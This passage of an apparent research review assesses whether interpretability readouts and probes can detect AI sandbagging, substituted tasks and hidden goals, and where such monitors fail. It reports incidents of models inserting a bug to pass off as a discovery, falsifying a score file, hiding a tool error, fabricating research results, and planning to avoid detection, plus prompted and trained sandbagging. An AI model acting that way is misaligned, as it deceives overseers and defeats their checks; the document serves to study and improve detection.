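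Nguyen and colleagues conclude that steering with features can partly uncover sandbagging. I think this overstates the evidence. The questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. The model scored well below that, at 15.6%, which means it was using what it knew to avoid correct answers. Anything that disrupted this effort would raise the score towards 25%, and none of the features raised it much further. The emoticon feature has no obvious connection with sandbagging, yet it worked almost as well as the best one. Most of the other effective features did concern deception, testing or multiple-choice answers, so steering may also have a real effect on sandbagging, but we can't tell that apart from disruption using accuracy alone.

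The probe results resemble those from the Minerva model, where a probe could detect the truth but removing the probe's direction did not restore any correct answers. A direction can identify a test without being what causes the model to sandbag. A label such as "test" or "evaluation" could have the same weakness.

### Sandbagging from training

Sandbagging is harder to detect when it is trained into a model, because the prompt then contains no instruction to fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published by AISI in December 2025, describes the most realistic attempt to detect this kind of sandbagging. A red team trained five models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three were benign but had distracting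 habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying probes for deception. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three benign models. In the second phase, it could also train the models, and it found the sandbagger it had missed. It still classified only two models correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

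The probes worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but they also responded to the benign models' odd behavior, and the blue team found it hard to know when to trust them. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance. It sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The study had only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game, which was too few to estimate how often any method would work.

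Their red team also found that sandbaggers were harder to detect when it trained them to copy the answers of a genuinely weaker model. Training a model to behave as if it had instructions to underperform may leave some trace of those instructions, but a model that copies weak answers may not need any concept of underperforming. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sandbaggers may lack "a robust self-conceptualisation of sandbagging". If someone applied the J-lens to these models and found nothing, we wouldn't know whether the label didn't reflect the process or there was no intention to detect.

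Results from Soopal and colleagues show that a fair test of labels would need to include models with harmless fine-tuning. They trained small open-weight models to fail mathematics word problems when the prompt contained a marker announcing an external audit. In one model, the marker cut accuracy from 54% to 2% but left scores on a general knowledge exam almost unchanged. A probe perfectly distinguished a sandbagging model from the original, but it also flagged 99% of examples from models with harmless fine-tuning, so it was detecting fine-tuning rather than sandbagging.

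They then compared each sandbagger with a model trained on the same prompts but with correct answers. The probe again worked perfectly within a matched pair. But on models from new training runs, it met the researchers' standard in only one case out of five, or two out of five when they trained it on a wider range of harmless models. Some probes flagged a harmless model whose only response to the audit marker was to change the format of its answers. A label such as "audit" could fail in the same way, because it might show that the model had detected the marker but not what the model did in response.

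The researchers also found that eight other models sandbagged under one prompt but not another. The marker lowered accuracy by 40 points or more under the prompt used to build each model. It made little difference under the prompt used to test the detectors, which left out an instruction to work step by step. If labels read from these models under the second prompt showed no sign of sandbagging, they would be right. Any study of coverage therefore has to confirm that the model is underperforming when its labels are read.

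Testing a detector on text from several models can also make it look better than it is. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* found that deception probes caught 89% of sandbagging when the examples came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when it controlled for which model had produced the text. The probes had learned to recognise the models. A method that ignores internal states and looks for inconsistent answers to the same question in different contexts caught 67%, with a 5% false alarm rate. If 20 in 10,000 episodes involve sandbagging, as assumed earlier, this method would raise about 13 true alarms and 500 false ones over those 10,000 episodes.

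Some detectors show where a problem is but not what it is. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a trigger. The method flagged a very large anomaly on ordinary multiple-choice questions, using only the model's internal states. An auditor would then know which questions to investigate, if the test set included some of that type. A decoded label might then suggest why those questions are different.

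### Spontaneous sandbagging

A model that sandbags for its own reasons would be the most important case to detect, and it may also be the easiest to detect from labels. The model would have to recognise the test, work out that a low score helps it, and choose plausible wrong answers. Each step could show up as words in the readout, especially if the model hasn't practised it.

*Propensities Please* (2026) describes a way to produce something close to this. The researchers give a model 20 ordinary data-analysis questions and tell it that a high score would count as evidence of a dangerous ability, sabotaging research unnoticed. They train the model on synthetic documents that make this claim more credible, but they don't tell it to fail. An answer counts as sandbagging only if it is wrong and another model, after reading the transcript and the reasoning, judges that the mistake was deliberate.

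Researchers can test a label this way only when the model's written reasoning reveals that it failed on purpose. They would count a model that silently decided to fail as honest. Labels would be most useful in those silent cases, but researchers would have no independent evidence that the labels were right.

Evidence that a model recognises a test is also a poor substitute for a sandbagging label, because models often recognise tests. Anthropic reports that autoencoder descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. A monitor that treated this awareness as a sign of sandbagging would flag about a quarter of the benchmark, whether or not the model was sandbagging.

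Looking for the correct answer may be easier than looking for a label. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses the J-lens in this way with 16 pairs of customer records. The model has to say whether a customer is eligible for something, and each pair has one record where the customer is eligible and one where they aren't. The paper compares the strength of "yes" and "no" as the model reads the record, at the end of the question, and at the first word of its answer. It does this under both honest and deceptive framing to measure whether a deceptive model leans towards the truth before it lies. The same design would suit the chemistry question. If "C" were strong until the model answered B, we would know that the model wasn't simply ignorant of the correct answer.

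We still wouldn't know that it had failed on purpose. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 works on a geometry problem whose answer is 24. The model repeatedly derives 24 but keeps writing 48, with increasing signs of frustration, and finally answers 48. Nothing in its reasoning suggests that it planned to fail, even though it had the correct answer.

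### Four substituted tasks in an audit

Direct evidence about task substitution comes from words decoded during Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6, in which Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to examine four incidents.

| What the model did | Decoded words | When they appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system, so inserted one and planned to present it as a discovery | "panic" | At the comma where it changed its plan |
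| | "fake" | At the verb "add", before it had written any word suggesting deception |
| Edited the file that held a performance score | "realistic" | In the sentence where it decided to edit the file |
| | "manipulation" | As it typed the false values |
| Replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't say so | "hiding" | As it called the tool, before any output came back |
| | "secret" | Just after the wrong output appeared |
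| Had a second agent approve its action, then treated the approval as a human's | "fake", "fraud" | As it wrote the message |
| | "unsafe" | As it took the action |

The words appeared before or during the act in every incident, which is good timing for a monitor. One that reacted to "fake" at "add" could have stopped the model before it inserted the bug. The results also count somewhat against the sceptical view, which predicted that a model editing its score file would carry a label like "optimising". The model may have carried that label too, since the researchers report only the words they found revealing, but an instruction to improve a system would not suggest "manipulation". "Realistic" fits the conditional view, because a model that invents numbers has to think about whether they look plausible.

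But none of the words names the substituted task. "Fake" and "fraud" are closer to judgements about what the model is doing, and a supervisor would have to read the transcript to find out what was fake. These words may still be enough for a monitor used to choose transcripts for review.

"Hiding" is a less convincing success because it appeared before the tool had returned a wrong value, when the model had nothing to hide. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. It would presumably have appeared even if the tool had worked properly, which would have been a false alarm. "Secret" is better evidence because it followed the wrong output, although the same prompt could also have made it more likely.

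In a related incident, a reader could easily have misunderstood what a word in the readout referred to. An auditing agent invited Claude Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about, and the model chose recent interpretability research. The agent returned invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. As the model read them, "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" filled the readout, accurately describing the results. The model then ignored the results and reported some interpretability progress that it had made up. A monitor would have been right to raise an alarm at "fake", but the word referred to the search results, not to the model's own invented reply.

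Researchers picked these incidents and read the J-lens output by hand. They don't report how many other substituted tasks left no such words, or how often "fake" appears in honest work. The word could be common in programming, since developers routinely write fake data and fake services to test their code. Without those figures, we can't use these four incidents to estimate the false-alarm rate or the share of substituted tasks that such words would reveal.

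Nobody tested whether the label affected the model's behavior in the four incidents either. In the first, "fake" persisted while the model went back and forth between inserting the bug and making another honest attempt to find one. The label may have been part of the plan to deceive, or part of what made the model hesitate. Removing it and rerunning the session many times would help distinguish these. If "fake" was holding the model back, the model would insert the bug more often without it.

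An automated auditor has also examined a case like the third incident. Opus 4.6's calculator returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The auditor judged claims about the model's thinking about as well with J-lens readouts as with autoencoder descriptions. But it was given the claims to check, whereas a monitor would have to notice the problem without a list of possibilities.

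### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports another case from a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. When the model cheated on a training task, autoencoder descriptions indicated that it was thinking about how to avoid detection. Such a description is closer to what a supervisor needs than "fake" or "panic" because it gives a purpose as well as a judgement. A model that believes it is doing the assigned task acceptably has no reason to plan how to avoid detection.

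It is still a single case, and autoencoder descriptions can invent details, so Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across many descriptions. Invented claims about the text are easy to catch by checking the transcript, but a claim that the model wanted to avoid detection can't be checked this way. The method also takes a lot of compute. The verbalizer generates hundreds of tokens for each internal state, so Anthropic considers it impractical for every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. A detector that used less compute would have to choose which moments to describe.

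### Detecting a change of task without words

A detector can detect a change of task without naming the new task. In 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues built a probe for "task drift", which happens when a model reads outside material, such as a web page, and begins to follow instructions hidden in it. They recorded the model's internal state before and after it read the material and trained a simple classifier on the difference. This method doesn't need a vocabulary of tasks, but it does require knowing where the new task might have come from. When Opus 4.6 invented a bug, the idea came from the model itself, so there was no outside document to measure before and after. A supervisor could compare the current state with the one just after the assignment, but an honest model's state would also change a lot over a long coding session.

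In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) detect a substituted or additional task by questioning the model about it. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secretly instructed them to carry out a side task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and supplied the answer "No." They then applied a probe to the model's internal states to detect whether this answer was a lie, and compared the probe's score for "No" with its score for "Yes."

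The probe was trained on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model said something it had reason to believe was false. Most were unrelated to side tasks. On 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a test of sabotage by AI agents, the probe scored steps taken after the side task began higher than other steps 98.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, a second set of tasks, the figures were 98.0% for the probe and 97.6% for the monitor.

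The probe has a small advantage over reading the text, and it takes far less compute to run than a large monitoring model. Unlike a word list, it doesn't require anyone to guess whether the side task will appear as "fake", "hiding" or something else. But it gives the supervisor only a score, which doesn't reveal what the model did.

As with prompted sandbagging, the instruction for the side task was in the model's context, so the probe may have detected the instruction rather than the side task itself. The researchers partly guarded against this by counting steps as innocent if the model had read the instruction but not yet started the side task. The result still doesn't show that the probe would catch a model that switched tasks on its own initiative. On the longer BashArena runs, the general question caused too many false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden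 side task".

A supervisor could try the same approach on the chemistry question. After the model answers B, the supervisor could ask whether that was its best answer and apply the probe as it says yes. A model that had worked out C would be lying, whereas an honest model that doesn't know any chemistry could give the same answers truthfully. A model trained to copy a weaker one might escape this test too, if it had never worked out that the answer was C.

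## Whether the readout says more than the prompt already does

The probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues built to catch secret side tasks was at most one percentage point better than a monitor that read only the agent's actions. Few tests of decoded words include a comparison like this, and many of the labels described so far would do badly in one. An observer could guess "counting" from the prompt "Count to five", and "spider" from a prompt about an animal that spins webs. Swaps showed that Claude was using "spider", so the label passed the test of causal dependence, but an observer who had read the prompt would learn nothing new from it.

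Denamganaï worked out what a readout could add in principle. A model's internal state depends on only two things: the text it has read and its weights, the numbers that training has set. If the text alone settles a question, such as which language a passage is in, then someone who has fully understood the text can learn nothing more about it from the state. In symbols,

I(Y; Z | T) = 0

where Y is the answer to the question, T is the text, Z is a description of the state, and I measures how much Z reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows T. A busy reviewer might still find Z a handy summary of a long transcript. But a readout can only add information about things that depend on the weights, such as a habit from training or the real cause of an answer. These are also the things a supervisor most needs to know.

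### Benchmarks that the text already solved

Before natural language autoencoders, researchers had other ways to make one model describe another's internal states. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined two of them. Patchscopes inserts a single state from the target model into the describing model, and needs no extra training if the two are copies of the same model. Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the states for a whole passage and trains the describing model to answer questions about them. Earlier work had tested both methods on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a control that gave the describing model the original text but no internal states.

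| What the describing model received | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| States for the whole passage (LIT) | 64% | 61% |
| One state (Patchscopes) | 38% | 27% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

A good score on these questions therefore couldn't show that a description revealed anything about the target model. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the original text from the states. Answering from the rebuilt text worked about as well as LIT on most kinds of question, so LIT could have succeeded by recovering the prompt and using its own general knowledge.

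They then designed a task, PersonaQA, in which general knowledge wouldn't help. They invented people, gave each one attributes such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target model on biographies and interviews of them. In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the person's name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, but a model given only the question, and not trained on these people, got 36%, so LIT's score may not come entirely from reading what the target had learned.

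In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them. LIT got no more than 8% right on food, drink, music, sport and board games. Its answers fitted the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned, so they mostly reflected LIT's own associations with the names. Patchscopes still got about a quarter of the sports and board games right, but it had one attempt per layer of the describing model, and there are few popular sports to guess from. In the third version, the attributes were invented too, and both methods scored zero.

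The states did contain some of the missing information. In a follow-up with no more than ten possible values for each attribute, a simple probe got 25% right, compared with 10% for guessing. LIT still scored zero, even after the researchers had taught the describing model about the invented people. The probe's task was easier because it chose from a fixed list, while the describing model had to produce the invented word unaided.

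A hidden goal resembles an invented person's favourite food, since both come from the target model's training and need not appear in the prompt. The verbalizer in the chocolate audit shared the audited model's knowledge, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a verbalizer without that knowledge might have described its own prediction instead. Autoencoders might do better because, unlike Patchscopes and LIT, they learn by rebuilding the model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't settle this with their quantitative tests, which they use only to compare autoencoders with one another. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on every test.

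### The steps of silent arithmetic

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 and then 42, but anyone who can do the arithmetic could have predicted both numbers. Wrong answers are a better test, because an observer who can solve the problem still doesn't know where the model went wrong.

In 2026, researchers tried this with the public autoencoders for three open-weight models. The models had to answer school competition problems without writing any working first, and the verbalizer described the model's state just before the answer. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each got 45 right.

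| What the description contained | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer, among other numbers or alone | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| The model's answer, clearly singled out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| Something like a worked solution | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The descriptions were least informative when the models were wrong, which is when a description could have added the most. This could be because the verbalizer recovered parts of the problem and made up a plausible solution, or because the models were guessing and there were no steps to describe. To test the first explanation, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write fake descriptions from the problem statement alone. The reconstructor recovered the state as well from the best of ten fakes as from the genuine description.

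One genuine description did seem to explain a mistake, suggesting that Gemma had looked for a pseudoprime, a number that passes some tests for being prime but isn't prime. But Claude Opus guessed the same mistake without seeing the description, much as the guesses of Nisbett and Wilson's observers matched people's reports about themselves.

These autoencoders may be too inaccurate for arithmetic. When the researchers changed only the price of a can of soup in one problem, in all three models the average state across all the versions approximated each true state better than the autoencoder's reconstruction did. The autoencoders' errors were larger than the differences that the calculation depended on, so more accurate autoencoders might succeed.

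### Whether a hint caused the answer

Denamganaï ran a test in which the transcript doesn't reveal whether a hint caused the model's answer, but the experimenter knows. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. If a model answers B without a hint but D when the prompt adds that a professor favours D, the hint caused the answer. In a matching control, the professor favours B and the model still answers B, so the hint made no difference. The answer matches the hint in both transcripts, so only the run without a hint shows whether the hint changed the answer.

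A probe could partly distinguish the two cases from the model's internal state. Denamganaï scored it by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe scores an example of one case higher than an example of the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe reached 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 to 0.87 for Gemma, depending on the set of questions.

The autoencoders' descriptions contained almost none of this. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Monitors that read the descriptions scored at most 8% on Denamganaï's scale, which runs from 0% (no better than shuffled evidence) to 100%. The logit lens and an activation oracle did no better.

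Hints that changed an answer always pointed to a wrong option, so a monitor with knowledge of the subject could score well by assuming that every wrong hint had changed the answer. To prevent this, Denamganaï also scored the monitors on prompts where every hint was wrong. In this test, a monitor that read Qwen's prompt scored 17%, perhaps by judging how tempting each hint was. A language model that read only the descriptions gained nothing. For Gemma, a monitor that read the prompt scored only 4%.

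These descriptions came from one position, just before the answer, where the probe worked best. A description of an earlier position might have included the hint. Denamganaï also didn't test the J-lens. Still, this result counts most against the descriptions, because the state contained the information, the prompt didn't reveal it, and someone reading the descriptions would have missed it.

### How false details survive training

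The two halves of an autoencoder train together, so they could settle on a private code. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "honest" for every deceptive state and "deceptive" for every honest one. If the reconstructor learned the same reversal, it would rebuild every state as well as before, but a human reader would get everything backwards. Denamganaï proves that this holds for any consistent relabelling σ of the descriptions, because the reconstructor can undo it:

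rebuild(σ⁻¹(σ(describe(h)))) = rebuild(describe(h))

A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who started one autoencoder on implausible descriptions. After training, it captured almost as much of the variance as a standard autoencoder (68% versus 70%), but a judge found far fewer of its claims plausible (0.7% versus 7.6%).

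Private codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their descriptions, shuffled the bullet points and translated the text into French, and the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Denamganaï gave each model's reconstructor the other model's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did as well on Qwen's descriptions as Qwen's own did. Qwen's reconstructor did worse than Gemma's own on Gemma's descriptions, but only when these were in their original wording.

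The verbalizer's warm-up is a more ordinary source of false detail. The verbalizer begins by imitating summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 listed what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each piece of text. These summaries are an outsider's guesses about what a model would be thinking, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for them "leads the witness".

The later training can leave a false detail in place if it helps a reconstructor get closer to the right state. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the text didn't mention, and a reconstructor could still find that name useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted claims one at a time. Removing true claims worsened the reconstruction most, but removing false claims that were relevant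 to the text worsened it more than removing irrelevant ones. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Looking for recurring themes is a sensible way to avoid errors. But someone who has read the prompt already knows the theme of the text, so the most reliable part of a description may add the least information.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* proposes a method, the oracle lens, that prevents the two halves from adapting to each other. The researchers train a reconstructor to turn phrases into template-lens vectors and freeze it. They then train a second model to choose phrases from which the frozen reconstructor can rebuild the state. On the blackmail test, the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and" while Claude Haiku 4.5 was reading an email's sign-off. It captures much less of the state than an autoencoder does.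 The researchers suspect that it also produces less invented content, but they haven't measured this.

### Comparing the instruments

The same researchers' J-lens score for suspicion of a test agreed fairly well with the autoencoder method's results, with an AUC of 0.853, but it would be less useful in practice than that figure suggests. The autoencoder method had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions at the start of Claude Opus 4.6's turns, and the researchers scored only a sample of the rest. If that sample was representative, about 14,000 unflagged positions would rank above a typical flagged one. The autoencoder could have missed real suspicion at some of these positions, but the comparison doesn't reveal which ones.

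An auditing agent also judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The agent was the same model each time and could query the J-lens, an autoencoder or sparse autoencoder features. It earned up to ten points per claim, half for the right verdict and half for good evidence. With the J-lens, it scored about as well as with the autoencoder on suspicion of a test, planning a rhyme, the faulty calculator and the geometry problem. It did worse on reward hacking (4.5 against 10.0) and on a case where Opus 4.6 switched languages (6.0 against 9.9). The J-lens did better than sparse features on four claims and worse on one. Sparse features had also been little help in the audit for a hidden goal, where they revealed "chocolate in recipes" but not reward-model bias.

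Because the answer key came from the autoencoder, an agent that relied on the J-lens would have lost points for correctly finding no sign of a motive that the autoencoder had falsely reported. Even without a shared answer key, two instruments that read the same states can make the same mistake. If both mainly recovered the theme of the prompt, their results would match closely but add nothing to what the prompt already shows. A known fact, such as the model's answer without a hint, is a better standard because it doesn't come from reading the states.

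The language case has some outside evidence. A user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The J-lens, read at a single layer, showed no Russian words at that point, and the agent concluded that the idea of Russian was not yet present in the model. But the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

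This makes it likely that the autoencoder was right and the J-lens missed something. The researchers found the same pattern in five transcripts, where the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions named that language well before the reply and rarely mentioned others. Someone who read only the English prompts would have had little reason to expect these languages, so this is the best evidence that a readout can add information. But the researchers chose transcripts in which the model switched, and they don't report how often the descriptions name a foreign language when the model then replies in English.

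### What the reader brings

Someone still has to interpret a J-lens readout. The agent's instructions were to treat the words as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence", to look for groups of related words, and to trust an idea more if it appeared at several layers, although the tool returned only one layer.

Readers can fill the gaps in such a list with what they already know. Given "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", a reader who knows that the prompt offers a reward for even numbers will probably infer that the reward is influencing the model, while a reader who hasn't seen the prompt might think of a game show. The first reader may credit the readout with information that came from the prompt.

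A question can introduce a theory in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted descriptions because asking an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian would have suggested the answer. In their tests, rewording a question could move an oracle's score by about ten percentage points. But a person who searches hundreds of unprompted descriptions for signs of Russian also starts with a theory, which can influence what they find.

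One safeguard is to give some readers the right prompt with a readout from a different conversation. If they still find a hidden motive, they inferred it from the prompt or imagined it. Denamganaï used a similar control, and some monitors could partly identify the true account even with the wrong evidence, because the wording of the choices contained clues.

A supervisor who already has the transcript also needs to know how well a reader does with the transcript alone. In the comparison of auditing agents, each agent had the transcript, the claims to check and one of the three tools, and the researchers report no score for an agent without a tool. Some of the 18 claims may have been easy to judge from the transcript. The J-lens could match the autoencoder on those claims without either tool contributing anything.

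## How instructions and training change the label

Reading a model's internal state with a lens doesn't change its output, whereas asking people to explain their thoughts can change how well they do a task. The label could still fail the test of non-reactivity if it changes when a prompt tells the model what to think about, or after developers train the model on text related to what the label shows.

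### Copying a sentence while thinking of fruit

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model copied the sentence as usual, but halfway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top word in the J-lens readout at a range of layers. At other layers the top words included "imagine", "thinking" and "focused", which name the mental activity.

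The researchers then compared several kinds of instruction on Claude models of different sizes, using five to eight phrasings of each. The table gives the general pattern for two tasks: thinking of something from a category and working out a sum.

| Instruction | Example | How often the concept topped the readout |
|---|---|---|
| None | The prompt doesn't name the concept | Almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Sometimes, but well below a bare mention |
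| Mention | The prompt names X and asks for nothing | On most trials |
| Don't think | "Whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as with a bare mention |
| Focus | "Concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than with a bare mention |

"Ignore" may work better than "don't think" because the model has to represent a concept in order to avoid it. Claude became worse at not naming France after researchers removed "France" from its early workspace layers. Calling a concept irrelevant gives the model no such reason to retrieve it. Gurnee and colleagues also distinguish between irrelevant and forbidden concepts, but they didn't test why the distinction matters.

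The researchers compare the result to the "white bear" effect, in which people told to suppress a thought have it more often than people given no instruction. The comparison is fairly loose, because forbidding a concept didn't make it more common than simply mentioning it. Since an instruction to avoid a concept also mentions it, the word's presence in the prompt could explain the whole effect.

This matters for monitoring because developers often tell models what not to do. If a system prompt says "never falsify results", the word "falsify" might appear in the readout even when the model is working honestly.

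### Tests on other models

Gurnee and colleagues counted a trial as positive if the concept topped the list at any layer and any position, so a brief appearance counted as much as a constant one. An earlier study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), measured average strength instead. Lindsey had Claude models write a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely the model's state matched a concept vector for that word as the model wrote. Gurnee and colleagues later used the same kind of vector in their swaps.

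All the models represented the word more strongly when instructed to think about it. When instructed not to, they represented it less strongly, but still slightly more than unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had a similar effect to a direct instruction. Sentences that merely mentioned the word in a positive or negative way produced a much smaller difference, or none. The two studies are compatible, because a forbidden concept can be weaker on average and still rank first in the readout at some point.

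In 2026, researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. They found the same gap between "think" and "don't think" in every model, with no clear trend by size. The smallest model is unlikely to have a sophisticated ability to supervise its own thoughts. The result therefore favours a simpler mechanism that Lindsey had suggested, in which the instruction tags some tokens as worth attending to, and attention heads carry the word forward more or less strongly depending on the tag. Confirming this would require tracing the attention heads involved.

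In these models, calling the word irrelevant gave no more control than the original instructions. This may be because the researchers compared states with a whole concept vector, most of which lies outside the J-space in Claude. The imagined-Python experiment also suggested that instructions can change the J-space while leaving much of the rest of the representation unchanged.

The same researchers tested whether this control would help a model hide from a monitor. They told Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B to sandbag on questions about hazardous knowledge, and applied a deception probe to their internal states. Telling the models to lower the probe's score didn't lower it, and they continued to sandbag. This is reassuring, but the test covered only two models and used a probe rather than decoded words.

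Other models may have more control, and developers might not notice. Cheng (2026), in a series of brief posts titled *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### What suppression leaves behind

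An instruction to suppress a thought can add words to the readout. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge, "bridge" appeared anyway, along with "damn". They repeated this with 40 concepts. Words beginning with "fail" reached the top five on 93% of trials, and "damn" did so on 82%. In the base model, before training as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared in either model when they told it to think about the concept.

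The researchers tentatively suggest that the trained model registers its failure to suppress the thought. But the forbidden concept appeared on nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with, and "damn" may just be a response to the instruction. If so, a supervisor could learn the same thing more easily by reading the prompt. Words like "damn" would be more useful if they also appeared when a model tried to suppress a thought without being told to, which this experiment didn't test.

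Another thought might also displace a label. When Sonnet 4.5 had to keep two concepts in mind while copying, the concepts didn't seem to interfere with each other. At tokens where one was in the top ten, the other was too 46% of the time, compared with 53% in a control that measured them in separate prompts. A concept and a sum appeared together much less often (9%, compared with 29% in the control). The answer to the sum still reached the top five somewhere in the reply on 72% of trials, down from 95% when the model only had to do the sum. A monitor that read every token would usually have found the answer, but one that read only a few might have missed it.

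### Labels that come from ordinary training

The difference in "damn" between the base and trained models is one of several signs that ordinary training changes labels. In another test, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says the pain is gone. By the word "is", the trained model's readout contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The base model's readout contained "pain", "now" and "feels", and it contained the same words when the dose was a standard 1,000 mg. Training had added the assistant's assessment of the situation, which appeared before the user had finished the sentence.

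Such an assessment doesn't always affect what the model does next. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options with no obvious right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then made its reply begin with the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout, much more strongly than in the base model. In 88% of cases, however, the model went on to argue for the option the researchers had forced on it. In those cases, a monitor would have detected the conflict but wrongly predicted that the model would change course.

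### Training a model on reflections it never has to write

Gurnee and colleagues also changed labels on purpose. If the same J-space serves both speech and silent reasoning, then changing what a model would say about a situation should change how it acts there, even if nobody asks it to say anything. They tested this with a method called counterfactual reflection training:

1. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 start on 10,000 tasks and cut each attempt off at a random point. In some, the model had already misbehaved. In others, it only had the opportunity, or nothing was obviously at stake.
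2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection applying them to the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the reflection in response to the unfinished task and the question. Only the words of the reflection counted in training, so the model never practised behaving better in the task itself.

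In one example, the model had made a failing test pass by disabling part of the code. The reflection identified this as deceptive.

The researchers then tested the model without asking it to reflect. The first benchmark had 27 long transcripts in which an agent failed to find a software bug and then created one by editing the code. The model had to write a short progress report, which a grader scored from 0 (openly admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The second had 100 role-plays in which the model's instructions contained a hidden order to deceive, such as exaggerating a client's legal risk to earn higher fees. A score of 0 meant refusing and telling the user about the order, and 1 meant carrying it out.

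After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "constitution" were more prominent as the model read these prompts, before it wrote anything. To test whether these words mattered, the researchers ablated 176 of them on the first benchmark and 63 on the second, in both the original and the trained model.

| Model | Dishonesty in bug reports | Deception in role-plays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.38 |
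| Original, words ablated | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Trained | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Trained, words ablated | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Ablating the new words removed most of the trained model's improvement on the bug reports and had no effect on the original model. This is good evidence that the new words helped cause the improvement. But the original model is an imperfect control, because the words are barely present in it and removing them changes its internal state very little. Removing an equally large but unrelated part of the trained model's state would be a better comparison.

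The role-play result is weaker. Ablation raised the trained model's deception score from 0.05 to 0.23, but it also made the original model more deceptive. With the words ablated in both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower without ablation, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this remaining improvement depends on other words in the J-space or on changes the lens doesn't capture.

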